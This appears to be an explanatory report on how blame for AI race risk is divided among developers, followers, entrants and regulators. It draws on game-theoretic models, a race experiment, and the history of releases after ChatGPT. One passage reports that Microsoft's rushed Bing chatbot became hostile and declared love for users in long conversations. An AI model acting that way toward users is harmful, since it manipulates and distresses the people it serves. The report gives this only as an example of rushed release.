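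Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, the two are equally risky when decisiveness is about 6. When states learn each other's positions, they compete less hard if they are far apart but cut corners on safety if they are close. Luck weakens the incentive to cut corners, because a state that is nearly level with its rival can no longer guarantee victory by giving up a little safety. The 2013 result is therefore correct for a race that the slightest lead decides, but it is a poor guide to races in general.

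Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build them. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. More openness would probably have helped. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, and the United States, which had not treated its own programme as urgent, launched one within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues selected these cases to fit the theory, so the cases make both effects plausible but do not test how often each occurs.

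It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. The leader on Epoch AI's index changes often, which suggests that a small lead matters little a few months later. If so, decisiveness is low, and public rankings do more good than harm. But many developers expect AI to eventually improve itself, and the first company to reach that point might never lose its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive in its later stages, when people understand what remains to be done. If they are right, public rankings could become dangerous as the race goes on, even if they are useful now.

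Luck also gives the runner-up a more direct part in causing harm, because it sometimes wins and its own AI may then cause the disaster. In another version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome as well. This is closer to the AI industry, where the leader and its followers all release their AI systems. The competitors then take even less care, because each one's precautions still slow it down just as much but protect it less, now that part of the danger comes from its rival.

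### Dividing the danger

Removing the leader from the close race lowers the 80 per cent risk by 20 points, removing the runner-up lowers it by 40, and removing the third developer does nothing. These effects add up to 60 points, leaving 20 that are not attributed to any developer.

The Shapley value divides all 80 among the developers. The calculation has the developers join the race one at a time and assigns each the risk that its arrival adds. The first to arrive adds none, because a developer on its own has no reason to cut corners. The added risk depends on the order of arrival, so each developer's share is its average over all six possible orders.

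| Order of arrival | Leader adds | Runner-up adds | Third developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, runner-up, third | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Leader, third, runner-up | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Runner-up, leader, third | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Runner-up, third, leader | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Third, leader, runner-up | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Third, runner-up, leader | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| **Average, rounded** | **27** | **37** | **17** |

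The runner-up gets the largest share even though only the leader's AI can cause the disaster. The third developer gets 17 points because it would be a threat if either of the others were missing, even though its withdrawal alone would change nothing.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide blame within a group. In its main example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. Judged alone, each man gets almost no blame, although together they killed all the fish.

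Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by starting with the blame of the whole group. They ask how much the group could have lowered the chance of harm by acting together, and reduce its blame according to how hard that would have been. Fishermen with no common language bear little blame, while those who could easily have agreed on a system of fines bear a lot. They then divide the group's blame among its members under three conditions. The shares must add up to the whole, they must not depend on anyone's name, and a person who contributes more to the blame of every possible group must not get a smaller share. The Shapley value is the only division that meets all three.

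The same approach works for the close race. If developers lost nothing by withdrawing, any two could remove all 80 points by leaving together. Alone, the leader could remove 20, the runner-up 40 and the third developer none. Dividing the 80 points on this basis gives them the same shares of 27, 37 and 17, respectively.

The division is harder to interpret when one developer has a clear lead. Friedenberg and Halpern require that adding members to a group never lowers its blame, but the runner-up and the third developer would create a risk of 90 per cent by themselves, and adding the leader lowers it to 60. Averaging over the orders of arrival still gives the leader 8 points, the runner-up 28 and the third developer 23. If the capabilities were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.25, however, the leader's share would be minus 6. That makes sense as a statement about risk, because the leader keeps two evenly matched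 rivals from racing each other for first place. But it would be strange to say that the leader had negative blame, since its own AI would still have a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

### Why a share of the risk is not a share of blame

The three developers in the close race have the same values and reason the same way. If the leader and the runner-up swapped capabilities, they would swap shares too. The runner-up's extra ten points therefore come entirely from its position, and position alone does not make one competitor morally worse than another.

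Blame should also depend on what it would have cost each developer to act differently. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate this with a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill. Two members who voted against it have the same beliefs about everyone else, but changing her vote would have cost one of them 2,000 units, which gives her a degree of blame of 0.07, while the other would have faced a cost of only 500 and has a degree of 0.12. On this account, a company that can afford to slow down, as Google perhaps can, deserves more blame for not doing so than one that cannot, even if both add equally to the danger.

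There is also no agreed way to measure how much each party contributed to an outcome. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) compare several proposals in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?* One ranks causes by how necessary they were, which makes the runner-up matter most in the close race because its withdrawal would help most. Another gives the most weight to the cause closest in time to the harm, which would be the leader's release of its AI. Baron and colleagues conclude that people should stop looking for degrees of causation and ask directly what makes one party more culpable. When a driver who is texting collides with one who is watching the road, the texting driver is more to blame because he was careless, whether or not he was more of a cause.

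Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, is more sympathetic to the idea that responsibility depends on a person's causal contribution, but thinks the leading theories of causation cannot capture the differences that matter morally. More narrowly, the 37 points show that the runner-up's presence contributes greatly to the danger, so the runner-up cannot dismiss the race as the leader's doing.

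### What the model leaves out

According to the abstract of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 journal version, the practical lessons depend on whether the results hold in more realistic models. One unrealistic feature is that all the developers choose their safety levels once and at the same time. In the close race, the leader chooses 0.2 and the runner-up 0. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3 without telling anyone, the runner-up would win with no precautions and disaster would be certain.

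The result would be different if the leader could announce its choice and the runner-up could respond. If the leader announced a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up could win with just under 0.1, and the risk would be 90 per cent. If the leader announced 0.6 or more, the runner-up could win with 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60 per cent. The leader would therefore have to be much more careful to make the race safer, because a little more care would make it more dangerous. But it would also have to accept defeat, which at an enmity of 1 it considers no better than a disaster. Later models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let firms react to each other by changing speed during the race.

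The 2013 model also lets developers fine-tune their safety, whereas a government may have to choose between pausing and carrying on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states only those options, and assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if a state that carries on wins. When the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. When they fear it somewhat less, the state in front may pause while the one behind races, because the state behind gains more from speeding up. Neither outcome requires a treaty. The outcome in which only the leader pauses owes more to the restricted choice than to the difference Roussel and colleagues emphasise, which is that their model, unlike the 2013 one, allows a catastrophe to be worse than the prize is good. A greater fear of catastrophe has the same effect as lower enmity in the 2013 model.

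In some models, fear of disaster does not restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to wait or deploy, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it does not cancel out, because a runner-up that overtakes has to take less care than the leader would have, which makes disaster more likely. Which model is closer to the truth matters a great deal for blame, because a company has a reason to hold back if hurrying would add to the danger, and lacks that reason if the danger is the same either way.

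Finally, the model has no regulator, so the Shapley value divides all 80 points of risk among the developers and assigns none to a government that failed to act. A rule requiring complete safety from every developer is easy to add. In the close race, the scores would fall to minus 0.1, minus 0.3 and minus 0.7, the leader would still win, and the risk would be zero. A regulator able to impose this rule could therefore lower the risk by 80 points, twice as much as the runner-up could by withdrawing.

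The rule would benefit the leader more than the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1, while the runner-up's would stay at 0. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader would gain 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. A leader therefore has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, while a follower with high enough enmity has no such reason to support it, even though the rule would protect everyone outside the race.

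## Are followers and new entrants the ones who make a race dangerous?

In the 2013 model, the runner-up makes the leader careless but never releases anything itself. Real followers do release AI systems, sometimes before they know how to make them safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a race between two states in which the follower can cause a disaster. In each period, each state either deploys the technology it has or waits until it has learned how to reduce the risks. Deploying may win the race but may also cause a disaster that harms both states.

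Whether a follower deploys can depend on its enmity towards the leader, as an example with invented figures shows. In the 2013 model, a team's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe victory 1 minus enmity. Suppose a follower close behind the leader would have a 40 per cent chance of winning safely and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it deployed now. If neither happened, the leader would win safely, as it would if the follower waited. At an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.4 to the follower and deploying 0.56, so it deploys. At an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth 0.7 and deploying 0.68, so it waits.

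A follower far behind runs the same risk of disaster for almost no chance of winning. One that has caught up understands the technology better, so it can have the same 40 per cent chance of winning with less risk of disaster. It also has an even chance of winning if both states wait.

| Follower's position | Chance of winning by deploying | Chance of causing a disaster | Deploys if enmity is above |
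|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 1% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Close behind | 40% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Level | 40% | 5% | 0.22 |

As a follower with an enmity of 0.6 catches up, the risk from its own deployment rises from zero to 20 per cent and then falls to 5. For a follower with an enmity of 0.3, the risk stays at zero until it draws level, then rises to 5 per cent. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower cuts corners, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up.

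The case for blaming followers is strongest when they are both capable and desperate. The leader has some influence over both conditions. Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind may create more danger than letting it catch up or leaving it no chance at all. In the 2013 model, however, a closer runner-up always makes the leader less careful. Both effects could occur in the same race, and neither model establishes which is larger for AI.

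Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. If researchers cut the close follower's chance of causing a disaster from 20 to 15 per cent, it deploys at any enmity above 0.27 instead of 0.33. A follower with an enmity of 0.3 would then deploy instead of waiting, so its chance of causing a disaster would rise from zero to 15 per cent. A follower with an enmity of 0.6 would have deployed anyway, so the research makes it less dangerous. A leader that shares safety methods with its rivals therefore usually reduces the danger if they were already taking the risk, but may increase it if they were waiting.

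A follower can also bargain with the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some circumstances neither side gains by breaking such a pact, so it needs no outside enforcer. But when the rewards of being first are high, a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits. Where a pact is possible, a follower that never asks for one and a leader that refuses to share anything both have a weaker claim that they had to race.

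### What people did in an experimental race

These models assume that competitors calculate what is best for them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people actually do. They paired participants recruited online, and each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

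Unsafe development also earned more in each round, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

However, a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything he or she had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

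Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's taste for risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants at both risk levels chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time.

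The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after participants had not behaved as the original model predicted. Participants in this group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than in the other groups. So people did respond to risk, but only when the difference in risk was large.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so (coefficient 0.607, p-value 0.002). A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next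 by about 1.8.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048 when the regression included each player's first-round choice and 0.113 when it did not. After rounds in which both chose Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a slightly positive effect, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression, which assumes that position has the same effect whatever happened in the previous round, also gives a slightly positive estimate.

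The title therefore claims more than the experiment shows. "Drives" implies a cause, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the regressions show only associations. A title about copying rivals would have fitted the results better, although that finding is also uncertain. In the preregistered type of model, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 and the p-value rises to 0.057.

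Another difficulty is that both players start the game level and can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival. The player in front has therefore always taken less care so far, and it is unsurprising that winners played Unsafe more often than losers. For the same reason, the experiment cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effect of having been careful. Real developers may be behind because they have less money or worse chips, and these results are weak evidence about them.

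Another rule gave followers a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the higher payments without risk.

The winner also bore all the risk, since a setback cost the winner money and left the rival and everyone else unharmed. A careless AI developer endangers its competitors and the public too. People might take more care when others could be hurt, or less because they would bear only part of the loss. We can't tell which from the experiment, so it is evidence only about how people compete when they risk their own earnings. Its most useful result for the AI race is that carelessness may spread by imitation.

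### What a new entrant adds

An entrant can make a race more dangerous even if it is no more reckless than the companies already in it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they devote a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

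An invented example, not from their paper, produces the same pattern. Several companies have equal budgets, and each company's chance of finishing first equals its share of total spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed. A safe victory is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster costs every company 100. If each company chooses what is best for itself, the results are as follows:

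| Companies | Budget spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Average payoff to each company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |

A company's safety spending matters only if that company wins, which becomes less likely as more rivals enter the race. Extra speed also brings a smaller benefit in a crowded race, but its value falls more slowly than the value of safety spending, so companies have more reason to favour speed over safety.

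Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of companies at which the expected payoff reaches zero the critical market size, which is three in the example. Each company expects to gain from AGI if there are fewer than three and to lose if there are more, but even then all of them keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If one of the four companies in the example left, the other three would still create a 25 per cent risk of disaster, and the company that left would expect a payoff of minus 25 instead of minus 9.

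Outsiders are tempted to enter for the same reason. A company outside a three-company race expects a payoff of minus 25, and joining raises this to minus 9, a gain of 16. But its arrival lowers the average payoff of each of the other three from 0 to minus 9, so together they lose 27. It also raises the risk for everybody outside the industry from 25 to 27 per cent. The entrant shares responsibility for this increase with the established companies, which respond to its arrival by spending less on safety.

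The critical market size also affects what governments should do about chips and money. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster when the number of companies is below the critical size and raises it when the number is above. With few companies, extra resources can go towards safety as well as speed, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Restricting computing power might make a small industry more dangerous but could make a crowded one safer.

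Developers often enter a race to be the careful one, and the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave reasons like this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can sometimes help. It might win and produce a safer system, or it may encourage private companies to take more care.

In the invented example, a public developer's effect on risk depends largely on how cautious it is and whether it replaces a competitor. Suppose it joins two companies with the same budget as its own, each spending 20 per cent on speed. If it also spends 20 per cent, the companies respond to the extra competition by raising their share to 24 per cent, and the risk rises from 20 to 23 per cent. If it spends only 10 per cent, the companies raise their share to 22 per cent, and the risk stays at about 20 per cent. It does much more good if it replaces one of three companies. The remaining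 two then cut their speed spending from 25 to 22 per cent, and the risk falls from 25 to 20 per cent.

On these figures, a new entrant that is only as careful as the existing companies makes the race more dangerous. To justify entering on safety grounds, it would have to be much more careful than they are or persuade one of them to leave. The exact thresholds depend on invented rules, but a private founder who enters to make AI safer faces the same problem as the public developer.

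A company already in the race can do better by making a promise that its rival believes. If one of the two companies in the example commits to spending 10 per cent on speed, the other's best response is to cut its own share from 20 to about 15 per cent. The risk falls to 13 per cent and both companies are better off. But once its rival had slowed, the first company would gain by raising its share to 18 per cent, so an announcement alone would not be enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find a role for devices that make commitments binding.

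*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, and additional ones reduce recklessness. All competitors end up equally reckless, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless one's preferences determine the levels of recklessness at which the race can settle. A new entrant is harmful if it is more reckless than everyone already there, but may help if it is not. The two results make it hard to blame entrants simply for adding to the number of competitors without first knowing whether the AI industry is more like a contest over how to divide scarce resources or one in which everybody must match the boldest player.

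### Is it worse to move first?

A follower can say that it did not choose the pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports part of this defence by arguing that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race. A leader that can foresee this is partly responsible for a follower's decision to race. But the follower still makes that decision, and the leader's responsibility does not automatically reduce the follower's.

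A follower that blames its rival for starting the race has a better excuse if it would have stayed careful for as long as the rival did. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, each developer would have hurried even if the other had taken care, so neither can excuse itself this way.

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a simulation, based on their experiment, that includes players who start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Two such players who both start Safe stay Safe for the whole race, and two who both start Unsafe stay Unsafe, although either would switch if the other did. The opening move therefore matters a great deal between players who copy each other, and someone who opens with Unsafe bears more responsibility than someone who only responds to it.

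We have to infer from real companies' conduct whether they would have taken care. The evidence favours a follower that kept up its testing until a rival cut corners, went no further than the rival did, and slowed down again when the rival slowed. A follower that uses a rival's release as a reason to overtake it sets a new pace, and the next company can then claim that it is only responding. The lead changes hands so often among American companies that a company can go from responding to its rivals to provoking them within months.

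First movers sometimes claim that they too are responding, to a move they expect from a rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the fear of being beaten will dominate both sides' thinking. If that fear were a sufficient excuse, nobody would be responsible for starting a race, since each side could point to what it expected the other to do. A company or state that moves early should therefore have good evidence that its rival was about to move. The United States lacked such evidence when it rushed to build missiles in the late 1950s, because the Soviet lead it feared did not exist.

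Responding to a rival also gives a developer no special permission to endanger other people. Someone who defends himself against an attacker may be justified in hurting the attacker, but he needs a much stronger justification for putting bystanders at risk. Most of the people a careless AI developer endangers are bystanders, so although the developer may be able to answer a rival's complaint by saying that the rival started the race, it can't answer the public's complaint that way.

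A follower might reply that it is protecting the public, because its rival would misuse the technology. If true, that could be a good reason to compete, but it would be an equally good reason to move first. The justification therefore depends on the rival's likely conduct after winning, regardless of who started the race.

A company that responds to its rivals deserves some leniency when holding back would ruin it. If blame depends on how much a party would have lost by acting differently, as Friedenberg and Halpern propose, a follower that would lose its funding by pausing is less to blame than a leader that speeds up despite a comfortable lead. This reduces the blame on established followers more than on new entrants. Before a company enters, it has no customers or market position to lose, and any pressure it later feels comes from a race it chose to join.

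## Who escalated the race after ChatGPT was released?

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot that answered questions in fluent prose. It had a million users within five days. Google, Microsoft and the large Chinese technology companies rushed to release their own products, and Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* concludes that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race". Whether that conclusion is fair depends on what the other companies were already doing and whether they had to respond as they did.

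### What each company had before the release

Google could have released a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI did. In December 2022, the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz wrote that Google's researchers had developed the technology behind ChatGPT and that the company had already built LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival it. Google's subsidiary DeepMind had another chatbot, Sparrow. According to Tech Newsday's *Google issues Code Red over Microsoft investment in OpenAI*, Google kept its systems from the public because it worried about unethical behaviour and breaches of social norms.

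Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on an advertisement. Grant and Metz add that biased or abusive answers could have damaged a brand that Google had spent decades building. Because the delay protected both the public and the company, it is hard to say how much credit Google deserves for it.

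Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that even without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He said that in 2022 the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google.

In February 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had finished an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out and had held it back, partly for fear of setting off an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). He was describing his own good conduct more than three years later, so his account of the motive calls for some caution. But a research report had already praised the delay in October 2023, so he did not invent it afterwards.

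OpenAI, meanwhile, feared that a competitor would release a chatbot first. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and had told their staff to launch one within weeks. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid provoking its rivals, but if the report is right, OpenAI reacted to a rumour about Claude anyway. Anthropic might have prevented this by promising not to release first, if OpenAI had heard the promise and believed it.

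Altman was already thinking about releases as a way to hold rivals back. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board to propose a language model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as the company's 2020 model, GPT-3. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI was a British company that gave its models away.) He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new companies to raise money. The email became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the passage on his blog in July 2026.

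The email concerns a different product, and OpenAI did not release an open model at that time. But it shows that two months before ChatGPT, the head of OpenAI was considering how a release would affect competitors. He expected an early release to discourage them, but ChatGPT had the opposite effect.

OpenAI's board was responsible for making sure that the company benefited humanity. Helen Toner, then a member, later alleged that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning the board. Fortune (2024) lists this among several complaints she made about Altman. She had voted to dismiss him, so she was not a neutral witness. If she is right, the company bypassed the people best placed to ask whether the release might start a race. In OpenAI's favour, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and kept GPT-4 back for further testing until March 2023.

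### The first four months

In mid-December, Google's employees asked their managers about ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting. By 21 December, management had declared a "code red", according to The Logic's *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*. Pichai reorganised the work of many groups. Grant and Metz report that Google moved people from several departments to developing and releasing AI products, aiming for a conference in May. One of those departments was Trust and Safety, which normally works to prevent harmful uses of Google's products.

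Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from the company in 2019, also met executives in December to discuss its strategy. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported this in January, citing the New York Times. An internal presentation seen by the Times described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Google also planned to let development teams conduct their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

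This is the clearest evidence that ChatGPT made a rival less careful. Google changed its standards within two months of the release, even though it had earlier cited its chatbots' faults as reasons to wait. It also had an alternative, since it was already using language models to improve its search results. Many of the experts Grant and Metz consulted expected it to continue doing that rather than replace search with a chatbot.

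Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January. The newsletter article *Search War!* describes how Microsoft and Google announced rival search products built on chatbots in February, and how the Chinese search company Baidu announced plans of its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

Microsoft was freer than Google to wait. ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, whereas Microsoft had only a small share of the search market to lose. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's technology, so it was in no immediate danger of losing access to it. Hao, interviewed in *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), says that the partnership changed Microsoft's image from a slow giant to a star. Microsoft therefore stood to gain a great deal by hurrying but would have suffered little by waiting, which gives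 it a weaker excuse than Google.

Microsoft rushed the release of Bing's chatbot and was publicly embarrassed when the chatbot became hostile or declared its love for the user during long conversations. Within days of the first reports, Microsoft limited how long a conversation could last. The limit was quick and easy to introduce, and a longer trial with a few thousand users would probably have shown that it was needed.

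Between 14 and 21 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic released Claude, Baidu presented its Ernie Bot and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public. Anthropic stopped holding back once others had gone first, but it had done nothing to set the date. The Chinese companies were purely followers. Grant and Metz mention only American competitors in their account of Google's alarm, so there is little reason to think that Baidu's plans sped up anyone in California that winter.

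### How much was it worth to be first?

Companies rush to release products because they believe the first one on the market keeps an advantage. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Yijiashun Qi, 2026) models this belief. The paper is preliminary and no journal has reviewed it, but we can use its model to test Google's excuse.

Two identical companies each develop an AI model, whose quality improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Each company decides when to release its model. The first to release gets a market share α of more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. A company's payoff is its market share multiplied by the quality of its model at release, discounted for each year it waits. A poor model also harms the public, but the companies ignore this harm when deciding when to release.

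A company that expects its rival to release a model next week can do better by releasing its own this week. The rival can reason the same way, so the release date keeps getting earlier. This stops when the model would be so unfinished that releasing it first is worth no more than releasing a better one second and taking a smaller share of the market.

Suppose that a model's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is a perfect model, and that money loses value at 10 per cent a year. In Qi's example, the harm from a release is the square of the gap between the model's quality and 1. These assumptions give the following results, with harm set at 100 for a model with no development.

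| Share of the market for whoever is first | Time before the first release | Quality at release | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no advantage) | 29 months | 91% | 1 |
| 55% | 13 months | 65% | 12 |
| 60% | 9 months | 51% | 24 |
| 70% | 5 months | 32% | 46 |

Even a small advantage from releasing first is very damaging. If the first company gets 55 per cent of the market instead of 50, it releases in less than half the time. OpenAI's advantage looks much larger. Three years after the launch, the head of ChatGPT claimed that it had about 70 per cent of all use of AI assistants, a figure that UnHerd quotes. The claim was a boast made under pressure, and ChatGPT may owe its share to quality or marketing as well as to its early start. But a company that foresaw a share near 70 per cent would have had a strong reason to release early.

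The model offers less justification for Google's early release of Bard. In the model, once one company has released a product, the other has lost the advantage of being first, so its best choice is to take the full 29 months and release a good product. Google instead opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, when it could no longer claim to be trying to be first.

Google could reply that the model gives the second company the same share whether it arrives a month late or two years late, whereas real users form habits, and a latecomer may lose more of them with every month of delay. One Google executive called the effort make or break for the company's future. That fear was reasonable in December 2022, but it was probably exaggerated. By late 2025 Google had overtaken OpenAI on important tests despite starting second, and a few more months of work on Bard seem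 unlikely to have ruined it, though Google may have caught up because it hurried.

### The report that Altman objected to

Some people accused OpenAI early on of escalating the race, including Toner, who was then on its board. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions* at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper examines how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI.

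CSET proposes costly signals, which are statements or actions that harm the sender if it fails to keep its word. Anyone can announce that safety comes first, so a company gives rivals better evidence by losing money to act on that promise. The report describes four kinds of costly signal. A government or company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or spend money at the start, for example on testing facilities. It can also take on an ongoing expense, or pay now for something that may later earn the money back, such as a model whose workings are easier to understand.

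In its report's case study on language models, CSET treats Anthropic's delay in releasing its own model as a continuing cost, because the company gave up early customers it could not later win back. CSET argues that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "the frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

That phrase is an accusation that OpenAI provoked carelessness, not that it was careless itself, and the word "appeared" makes the accusation tentative. The praise for Anthropic is also open to objection, because waiting for a rival to go first shows that a company will not start a race, but not that it will stay out of one. Anthropic's signal was therefore real but limited, and it lasted only until March 2023.

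Altman called Toner and said that the paper could cause problems, according to *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's handling of data at the time. Toner replied that the paper was academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman then emailed OpenAI's executives to say he had reprimanded her. In the email, which Futurism quotes, he wrote, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

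The chief executive's quoted objection was that the criticism might do damage, and he is not reported to have said it was wrong. He could reasonably have been annoyed that one of his directors praised a competitor in print during an investigation. But part of the board's job was to judge whether the company was behaving safely, and a director who could not say publicly that a release had spurred corner-cutting would have been less able to do that.

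The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Toner said that the reason was a lack of trust, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*). The aftermath is more relevant to the race than the motive. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees said that they might follow him, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back.

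If OpenAI's board had wanted a slowdown, it could hardly have imposed one, because the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft. The company's structure had attracted some employees because they believed its non-profit board could stop commercial work in an emergency. Hao says that ChatGPT's success encouraged those who wanted to launch more products and alarmed those who feared the technology. It also brought in the money and customers that made the company hard to restrain. OpenAI had more freedom to hold back in November 2022 than a year later, which is a reason to judge the decision to release ChatGPT more strictly than the ones that followed.

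### The same pattern with the roles changed

By 2025 OpenAI was the company defending its position. In January the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best and that anyone could download. Altman said that having a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In August OpenAI released its own open model, gpt-oss, partly in response to the Chinese ones. Altman had proposed releasing an open model in 2022, but his aim then was to discourage rivals from releasing theirs.

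There is more specific evidence from this period that developers became less careful. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to look for dangers in its newest models, when it had once given them months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation could account for some of the reduction, since a computer can run a fixed set of tests overnight. But it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for, because people usually need time with a model to find them.

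Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and, according to Fortune, added it to its search engine faster than any previous model. Google had been more cautious in 2022, and its confidence grew gradually. The release of the first Gemini in December 2023 was tentative, and users soon attacked the model for producing historically false answers. Pichai had earlier given such faults as the reason for waiting, but Google had not fixed them when it released the model.

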